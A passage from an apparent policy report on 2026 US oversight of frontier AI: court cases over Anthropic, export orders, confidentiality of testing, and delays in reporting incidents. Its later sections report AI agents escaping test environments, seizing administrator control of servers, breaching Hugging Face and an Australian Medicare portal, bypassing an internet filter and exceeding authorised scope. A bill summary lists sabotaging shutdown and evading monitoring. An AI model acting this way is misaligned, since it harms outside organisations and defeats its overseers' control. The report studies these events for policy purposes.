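| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | 27 August: designation set aside | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

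The California court held that a company openly enforcing its contract terms was not an adversary engaged in sabotage, and called the government's record of its reasons "slim". It granted a permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

The appeals court in Washington read the other statute more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the statute did not require a bad motive. The majority accepted the Pentagon's worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to address hostile acts, and that contractors would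 now have to accept the secretary's terms or risk being designated a security threat.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) makes a similar point using the example of a software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying. That supplier could also "deny" the government access, so on the majority's reading it might count as a supply-chain risk. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that a company may decline the government's business but that the military can't depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military operations. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a contractor with no military work should have to stop using Claude, as the broader ban required.

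On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). Meanwhile, the designation under section 4713 bars contractors from using Claude in work covered by the relevant contracts, but not in other work.

The designation did not stop any release. While it was in force, Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 in June, and the company's reported value rose above $900 billion. But the ruling could change which safeguards developers build. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic because its model refused too many requests. Three months later, Commerce required a licence after researchers found that another model could be made to comply with requests it should have refused. A developer might satisfy both agencies by building separate versions for soldiers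 and the public, if each agency accepted the difference.

### Authority and review in court

An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. If a hosted model's answers are not exports, a letter from Commerce can't make them exports. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export law to target mere usage of a model. Because this use was new, no court had settled the question before Commerce acted. The order could still be legal, since an old law can cover a new product.

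A company that challenges an agency's decision normally relies on the Administrative Procedure Act. The act allows judges to set aside a decision if the agency exceeded its authority, ignored important evidence or skipped a required procedure. Judges look at the reasons the agency had when it acted, so officials can't easily defend a poor decision with a better explanation later.

Courts review export decisions much less strictly because Congress exempted most actions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or is plainly outside the agency's power, but courts rarely accept the second argument. FedEx made that argument against Commerce's export rules, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it in 2022. An export order therefore appeals to an official who wants to act quickly, because it takes effect immediately and is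 hard to challenge.

Legion, a company that makes software for lawyers, sued anyway. It had used Fable 5 to develop its products and employed Canadian engineers in Canada. Less than two weeks after the shutdown, it asked a federal court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Commerce lifted the controls by the end of the month, which gave Legion most of what it was asking for. Officials can sometimes avoid a ruling on a doubtful power by withdrawing an order while keeping the option of issuing another.

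### Speech and informal pressure

If releasing a model counts as speech, a government order forbidding it in advance could be a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before they were shown only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film, and carried the burden of proof. Lutnick's letter would fail that test, because it applied "until further notice" and left it to the company to sue.

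Supporters of controls can reply that model weights aren't speech, because no person writes them or can read them and they make a computer do something. Two appeals courts gave source code some protection around 2000, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* and *Junger v. Daley*, largely because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but neither case protects numbers that only a machine can use. The judges in *Bernstein* also held that the licensing of encryption exports was a prior restraint, but the full court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and never issued a new one.

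This is a reasonable argument about weights, but it doesn't settle the case of Fable 5, whose users received text and never the weights. Those users may have their own right to receive the text, though the law on chatbot text is unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to treat such text as protected speech. The argument about weights would matter most if Congress tried to ban their publication, which export law already does little to restrict.

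Even if the First Amendment protects a model's output, a court might uphold a restriction aimed at hacking rather than at ideas. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and accepted the government's security reasons. But Congress had passed that law for the purpose, and it has passed no such law for AI models.

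A developer also has speech rights that don't depend on the status of its model. Officials may not punish it for criticising them or for supporting AI regulation. Anthropic made such a claim against the Pentagon, but the appeals court rejected it, finding that the contract dispute, not the company's advocacy, had caused the designation.

The same free-speech rules can apply when officials make a request instead of an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It reminded the distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court found that it had set out to suppress the books and had succeeded. One distributor had given in to the commission, but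 the publishers were the ones who brought the case.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop working with it because of its views on guns. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the claim could go ahead. They considered the regulator's power over the insurers, the wording of her request, how the insurers understood it and whether she had mentioned consequences for refusing. In 2025, an appeals court held that she could not be held personally liable because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

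*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard such a claim can be to prove. Two states and five individuals said federal officials had pressured social media companies into removing posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show that government pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, was likely to harm them in the future. A customer who lost early access to GPT-5.6 would face the same difficulty, because OpenAI had its own safety reasons for a staggered release. Legion did not have this problem, because a formal letter had plainly caused Anthropic's shutdown.

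Kessler's testimony would be useful evidence for a developer because it shows an official with power over the companies linking refusal to a consequence. Asked whether the next company could be made to cooperate, he said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* concern pressure to suppress speech. A request to stop a model from criticising the president would almost certainly count as such pressure, while a request to delay a model because of its hacking skill may not.

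### Why developers seldom sue

Anthropic sued the Pentagon but not Commerce. It thought the export order was wrong but complied within hours and later said it was "grateful to the administration", as quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Differences between the two disputes explain much of this contrast.

Time was the main reason not to sue. Anthropic got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks by negotiating. The California half of its case against the Pentagon took about six months to reach a final decision, and the other half was still unresolved in November. A new model can lose much of its commercial lead in that time. A lawsuit might also have ended the daily talks, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the Pentagon case, negotiations had already failed, so Anthropic had little more to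 lose by suing.

Courts may also give little weight to a rich company's losses. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it described the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The court's September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Lyskawa (2026), *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

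Finally, a developer that wins in court may still gain little, because officials could issue a better-reasoned order or use another of their powers. For these reasons, the absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that developers think the government is acting legally.

### Proposals for an express power to halt a model

Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two of the four members of Congress who questioned Lutnick's order have proposed such powers. Jay Obernolte is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would allow emergency orders. Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, on 23 July, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*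 (2026).

A bill from Lieu and Moran would require large developers to keep the technical ability to restrict, slow or shut down their models. It covers a system if training it would cost more than $100 million at normal cloud prices, and if the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, could order a company to act after a "covered incident". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists several, including a model that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify.

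The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell a company to disable one ability or limit access, and order a full shutdown only if that was not enough. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could inspect its records and premises to check that it had complied.

| | Export order of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
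| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| What justifies it | Risk of transfer to foreign military intelligence | Loss of control or serious harm | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| What officials can require | A licence for access by foreign persons | Steps from limited access to full shutdown | Suspension or restriction of development, release or internal use |
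| Maximum fine for disobeying | $1 million for each criminal violation | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

The Kill Switch Act responded to a July incident in which experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a bill in time to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to do the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. His objection about speed is strong for an attack that lasts hours but weaker for a model that keeps behaving dangerously for weeks. The duty to build a working switch could also help the company itself react sooner.

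The definitions may be a bigger problem. The experimental models in the July incident were not yet products, so a rule limited to systems with outside users and large revenue might not have covered them. The bill also would not have covered Fable 5, because it is triggered when a model escapes control, not when a person gets past the model's safeguards.

Mayer Brown suggests a more modest change that needs no new law. Commerce could publish a temporary export classification for models above a stated technical threshold, so all developers would know in advance when they needed a licence. This would be fairer than a private letter to one company, but would still depend on the disputed claim that using a hosted model is an export.

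The time limits in the FRONTIER Act would not have helped Anthropic much either. A provisional order under that bill can last 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. Anthropic would have gained more from written reasons and from the graduated measures in the Kill Switch Act. Officials could then have described the weakness and given the company a few days to block it. Most users could have kept their access to Fable 5 while Anthropic trained the new classifier.

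## Confidentiality, secret rules and access for other governments

Anthropic says Commerce restricted Fable 5 because of a report by outside researchers. A government tester's report could also lead to a restriction, so before handing over an unreleased model, a developer has reason to ask who will see the findings.

### What a developer risks

A developer's trade secrets, such as a model's weights, training methods and launch date, are valuable because competitors don't know them. Once a secret becomes generally known, the law can punish whoever leaked it but can't make it secret again. Each copy of the weights outside the company is also another target for thieves.

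Testers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. UK AISI recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some of its staff may later join a competitor of a company whose model they tested.

Officials could also trade on what they learn. A tester who knows that an unreleased model can break into a listed company's main product could sell that company's shares before anyone else finds out.

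Finally, the government may use the findings against the developer. Most confidentiality rules don't address this risk because they limit who can see information but not how officials may use it.

### Legal protections and where they end

Executive Order 14409 requires the framework for reviewing models to include nondisclosure terms. A good nondisclosure agreement names the people who may use the model, limits what they may use it for and sets a date for deleting any copies. Axios reported that the framework provides for storage in high-security environments, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access during the 30-day review. Axios did not specify whether those limits apply to the government's employees or the developer's. If they apply to the developer's, the framework also restricts internal deployment.

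A nondisclosure agreement binds only those who sign it, so one with CAISI may not bind the Pentagon. Such an agreement also can't stop a federal employee from reporting wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from others. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this includes information a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer should therefore get that assurance in writing. The exemption doesn't cover rules that officials wrote themselves, and an agency can't use it to withhold information from Congress. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests*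 (2026) points out that agencies must also release any parts of a record they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency refuse a records request, but the penalties for officials who leak come from the Trade Secrets Act. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The company can't sue under the act, so it depends on federal prosecutors to enforce it. The act also doesn't stop an official from using the information in a lawful decision against the company.

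The 2012 STOCK Act confirms that federal officials may not trade on private information from their work. Such trades can be hard to detect, so a testing agency should also bar its staff from owning shares in AI developers or in the software companies whose products they test.

Classification gives stronger protection, because officials can show classified information only to people with a security clearance and a need to know it, and leaking it can be a serious crime. But it can keep a finding from the engineers who need to fix the problem. A 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

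The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some protection to companies that share information about cyber threats with the government. It exempts that information from FOIA and limits how regulators can use it against the company that shared it. The Act would not cover a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon. It is also temporary. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) warned that legal protections needed by GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, could expire on 30 September. An official who promises a developer the Act's protections should first check that they are still in force.

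In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers UK AISI because it is part of a government department. The department can refuse to release information if a company could sue over the breach of confidence. It can also refuse to protect commercial interests, but then it has to weigh them against the public interest. Here too, a written promise of confidentiality strengthens the developer's position.

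### Three kinds of secrecy

The government may want to keep secret a model's details, its test results or the rules of the review. The reasons for secrecy differ, and so does how long they apply.

| Information | Reason for secrecy | Reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Competitors and thieves could use them | Launch date until the announcement; weights for as long as the developer keeps them private |
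| Test results | They could show attackers what to do | Attack methods until someone fixes the flaw; general findings until release |
| Benchmark questions and threshold | A developer could train its model to score just below the threshold | While the benchmark is in use |
| Procedure, deadlines, criteria and appeals | Little, unless a passage reveals intelligence | Publish before the first review |

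The case for secrecy is strongest for model details, because the public gains little from knowing how a company trained a model, while a competitor could gain a lot.

Test results need a compromise between secrecy and publication. Publishing a working attack before the developer fixes the weakness would help criminals, but customers need to know roughly what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. UK AISI tells the developer about a weakness first, and one of its staff told The Star that companies then "try to fix it, report something back to us". It also publishes a summary of the model's capabilities and safeguards. CAISI has recently stopped publishing its results, so developers may learn of weaknesses that their customers never hear about.

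Secrecy is hardest to justify for the rules of the process, because a hostile government would learn little from knowing how many days a review lasts or who hears an appeal. It might learn more from the threshold, because the threshold shows which abilities worry American officials. The order already classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but Axios noted that it does not classify the framework.

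### The unpublished framework

After the meeting with selected companies on 4 August, only those taking part in the process were to know the framework's contents, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

According to Axios' sources, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. A group of officials from different offices conducts the review. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release. Results for those versions are more likely to apply to the public model, but the developer has less time before release to fix any problems the testers find.

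On 3 August, the day before the meeting, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly addressed their letter to the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce and to three White House officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. They asked for a reply within 30 days and argued that a rigorous and predictable process needed a law, according to MeriTalk.

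On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some passages, but asks it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The coalition also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers.

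That complaint is partly right. The framework excludes open models, so a company that publishes its weights may not need to submit anything. But Axios reported that the explicit protection applies to open models "once they've been released", so their position before release is less clear. A small developer that keeps its weights private needs to know whether its next model will be capable enough to be covered. Secrecy can also hurt the government. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears in the industry that companies might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

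Customers also have an interest in the rules. The head of Legion, the legal software company that sued over the loss of Fable 5, supported a lawsuit to obtain the framework (Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had filed the suit on 1 September against Commerce, the Treasury and two White House offices after requesting the records under FOIA.

On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 AI framework records, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index of the records.

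| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and a Commerce letter about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national security information. The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Exemption 3 covers information that another law, in this case the 2015 cybersecurity act, keeps secret. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, communications with the president and legal advice.

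The argument under Exemption 5 fits the draft order better than the framework. The exemption covers documents within or between agencies, and officials had already discussed the framework with companies. The 2015 act is also an awkward fit, because it mainly protects cyber threat information that companies share, not a procedure the government wrote. The classification claim is the most likely to succeed, because judges usually defer to the executive on national security. But a judge could ask whether everyone who read the framework had a clearance, and whether all seven pages needed protection.

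The draft order was the only record the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority. It dates from nine days before President Trump signed the final order, whose section on frontier models cites no statute. Officials may have a fuller legal justification, but their search didn't produce one.

The framework still appears to be unpublished. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal by early November. The White House met with companies on 3 December. Its statement about the meeting, as reported by CNA, set dates for the controls promised in the separate September accord but did not mention releasing the framework.

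### Favouritism in choosing trusted partners

A trusted partner gets a commercial advantage as well as a chance to repair its software. It can learn what the model does well, redesign its products and train its staff while its competitors wait. Project Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for at least nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. An official who can add or remove a partner can therefore help or harm a company without issuing a rule or spending money.

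The index of withheld records supports the reports that officials used this power. According to Bot Mutiny, the index describes the 28 records as messages to AI developers identifying partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The first is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 and more than a month before the framework was finished. The records do not show whether officials rejected anyone, or why.

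The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. In the other, a president holds back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders can't rule out favouritism when both the criteria and the list of partners are secret.

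The government says it is withholding the names because it took them from confidential customer lists. This is a good reason before a launch, when a list could reveal a developer's plans. It is weaker afterward, especially for partners that have announced their own participation, as many did with Project Glasswing.

The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever a president restricts a model. An override would be too slow for a preview like that of GPT-5.6, which lasted 13 days, but could work against a longer restriction. Officials could adopt several other safeguards without waiting for Congress:

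- Publish the criteria for choosing partners, such as responsibility for widely used software, the ability to repair it quickly and adequate security.
- Offer access on the same terms to direct competitors that meet the criteria, and to both main parties if either one gets it.
- Give a rejected company written reasons and a quick appeal to an official who did not make the decision.
- Require officials to withdraw from decisions about companies in which they or their families have a financial interest.
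- Set an end date for the preview, so that any unfair advantage is short.
- Show the full list to an inspector general and the relevant congressional committees, and publish it after general release unless a partner has a specific security reason for staying anonymous.

The developer should draft the first list of partners, because it knows its customers and has to support them. Officials who can only object for a stated reason have less opportunity to favour a friend than officials who choose the partners themselves.

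### The American request about UK AISI

Foreign governments can also lose early access because of a decision in Washington. In late September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

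A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners abroad. The official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The British government did not confirm or deny that it had lost access, but said UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

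UK AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, and it published the results on 28 September, a few days after the Politico report. Both accounts can be true because the request was about the order of testing. OpenAI could have given the model to UK AISI after the American tests but before the public release. The White House could also have made the request after UK AISI had received Astra, although this fits less well with the official's claim about "every" model.

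Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was a clearer loss for UK AISI. The model launched on 1 September, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible, according to the Greek news site Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

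The Mythos 5.1 launch is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that developers can freely refuse a UK AISI test. Anthropic may have left the institute out because Washington wanted it to. If so, the launch shows that UK AISI has only advisory power, but not that developers can refuse governments in general.

The order of testing can take away most of a foreign institute's time to test a model before release. In the earlier hypothetical release calendar, partners receive the model on day 60 and the public on day 90. If American testers have the model from day 30 to day 60, UK AISI can start on day 60 and has 30 days before general release. If they have it from day 60 to day 90 instead, UK AISI gets it on day 90, with the public. Testing at the same time would avoid this delay, but the White House would have to accept that a foreign government might learn of a flaw before American systems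 were protected.

The administration reversed its position within about three weeks. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

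He had reason to be cautious. The British and American institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute, but this did not prevent the September request. British secrecy also makes a loss of access harder to notice. In January 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the government would not give "a running commentary" on which models it was testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

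### Mythos and other allied governments

Britain was among the first foreign governments with access to Anthropic's Mythos models. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). UK AISI got that access through its relationship with Anthropic, though no British law required it.

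The European Commission was in a weaker position when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Its powers to demand access to a model did not begin until 2 August, so it needed the company's cooperation. Even now, the AI Act mainly applies to models that a company places on the European market. If a developer offers a model only to American partners, the Commission may have no legal right to test it, even though criminals could steal the model and use it against European hospitals and banks.

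American export controls can also prevent a developer from sharing a model with a foreign government, even when the developer is willing. While the Commerce Department's June order was in force, Anthropic could not give Mythos 5 to a European or British agency without the department's permission. The August framework did not clearly settle whether developers could share later models. Axios reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be "trusted partners", and that the European Union declined to comment. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

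Allies without their own access may be able to learn from Britain's tests. The UK AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May and a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June. But a developer's confidentiality terms may forbid the institute from sharing findings about an unreleased model, so methods are easier to share.

Allied officials should ask the developer for permission to receive test findings as well as access to the model. They should also ask Washington for a written commitment that covers future models and sets a maximum delay for American tests. If they can't get the model in time, they can still ask for a warning about the software flaws that affect their country, since a hospital, for example, can install a patch without knowing which model found the flaw.

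## Judging whether the arrangement works

Legislators, journalists, most companies and allied governments that can't test models themselves have to judge the American process from outside. The framework is unpublished, but they can look at what the process has produced. Six questions cover most of what they need to know, and each has an indicator that anyone could measure if officials and developers published the figures.

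| Question | Measurable sign |
|---|---|
| Which developers are covered? | Share of frontier developers with a testing agreement, and whether it includes models they never release |
| How early does notice come? | Days between notice and first internal use, partner access and general release |
| How deep does access go? | Versions supplied, days of testing, and whether testers can read the full record of each run |
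| Do findings change releases? | Recommendations that developers accepted and refused, with their reasons |
| Do developers report bad news promptly? | Days from the first internal alert to notice to government, and to public disclosure |
| Can the testing body last? | Legal basis, years of secure funding, length of directors' terms, and reports published |

These figures can mislead on their own. The number of evaluations is a poor measure of coverage unless it is compared with the number of models released in the same period. The reasons for changes to releases matter as well as the count, because a developer may change a release out of fear of another agency. A year without reported incidents could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody told the government.

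Full records matter because an AI agent can reach a correct result by a bad method. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process. A tester who checks only the booking would miss it.

### Prompt reporting in the summer of 2026

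Prompt reporting is the easiest of these to check, because many of the dates from three sets of incidents in 2026 are public.

OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring alert on 19 July led the company to connect its models to the attack on 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

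OpenAI therefore went public quickly, one day after making the connection. But it did not tell the victim until nine days after the attack began. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites the Wall Street Journal's count of roughly ten days.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. OpenAI repaired the server and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet the next day.

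These earlier events affected only OpenAI's own systems, but that was when a warning would have been most useful. An official who heard about the compromised server on 5 July would have had six days to urge OpenAI to keep the tests switched off before the attack on Hugging Face began. Public disclosure came 16 days after the compromise was discovered and 24 days after the June alert. A reporting deadline should run from when staff first investigate an alert, because otherwise a company that is slow to understand a problem gets more time to report it.

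The public announcement by OpenAI (2026) describes its work with Hugging Face and outside advisers but does not mention telling any government.

Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company disclosed three of them on 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the evaluations involved went back to April. If the earliest breach happened that month, the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later. Anthropic disclosed the fourth case in September. Without the dates on which Anthropic discovered the breaches, we can't tell whether it was slow to notice them or slow to report them.

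Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

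WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, citing Albanese. The June date is more reliable because it comes from government emails and messages later tabled in parliament. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* also puts the breach in June.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three breaches | Medicare portal |
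|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | From April | 19 June |
| Developer discovers its role | 20 July | Unknown | By 12 August |
| Developer tells a government | Unknown | Unknown | 10 September |
| Developer's role becomes public | 21 July | 30 July | 24 September |
| Start of event to notice to government | Unknown | Unknown | 83 days |
| Discovery to notice to government | Unknown | Unknown | At least 29 days |
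| Start of event to public disclosure | 10 days | Up to 120 days | 97 days |

The 29 days are the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the breach. New York's new law will allow 72 hours to report the incidents it covers. OpenAI may have needed time to check what the agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September, nine days after the email. A named contact, agreed in advance, would have prevented much of this delay.

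Officials may also want to keep bad news quiet. On 18 September, the security chief of the agency that ran the portal wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. This was reasonable if publicity could expose an unrepaired system, but the portal had already been offline for three days. Governments should agree on a date for public disclosure when they first receive a report.

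OpenAI introduced a disclosure framework in September. According to news coverage quoted in the Australian emails, the company promised to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. If a limit of 12 business days had applied from 12 August, the public would have learned of the Medicare breach by 28 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But a company that decides when an incident is ready can still delay the date from which the limit is counted.

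### Who decided to stop

On 26 June, OpenAI began the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that American officials had requested. The same day, agents in one of its internal evaluations took administrator control of the software server. Officials were influencing which customers could use a finished product, while the more immediate danger was in the company's test environment. The model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The 30-day review period in Executive Order 14409 is counted back from the date partners get access, so it never begins for such a model.

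OpenAI itself stopped the tests. Its staff began shutting down the evaluation on 19 July, and by 25 July the company had ended all training and use of the prototype. Larger pauses followed:

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run of this type until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
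- Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.
- OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around an internet filter on 20 September, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

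OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). These accounts attribute each decision to the company.

OpenAI gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, without a licensing authority having to refuse permission. Supporters of voluntary arrangements can reasonably cite this decision. The earlier pauses are weaker evidence of self-restraint, because the companies had already harmed outsiders and faced public criticism. By late September, OpenAI also faced a Senate investigation, so outside pressure may have influenced even the GPT-6.1 Astra decision.

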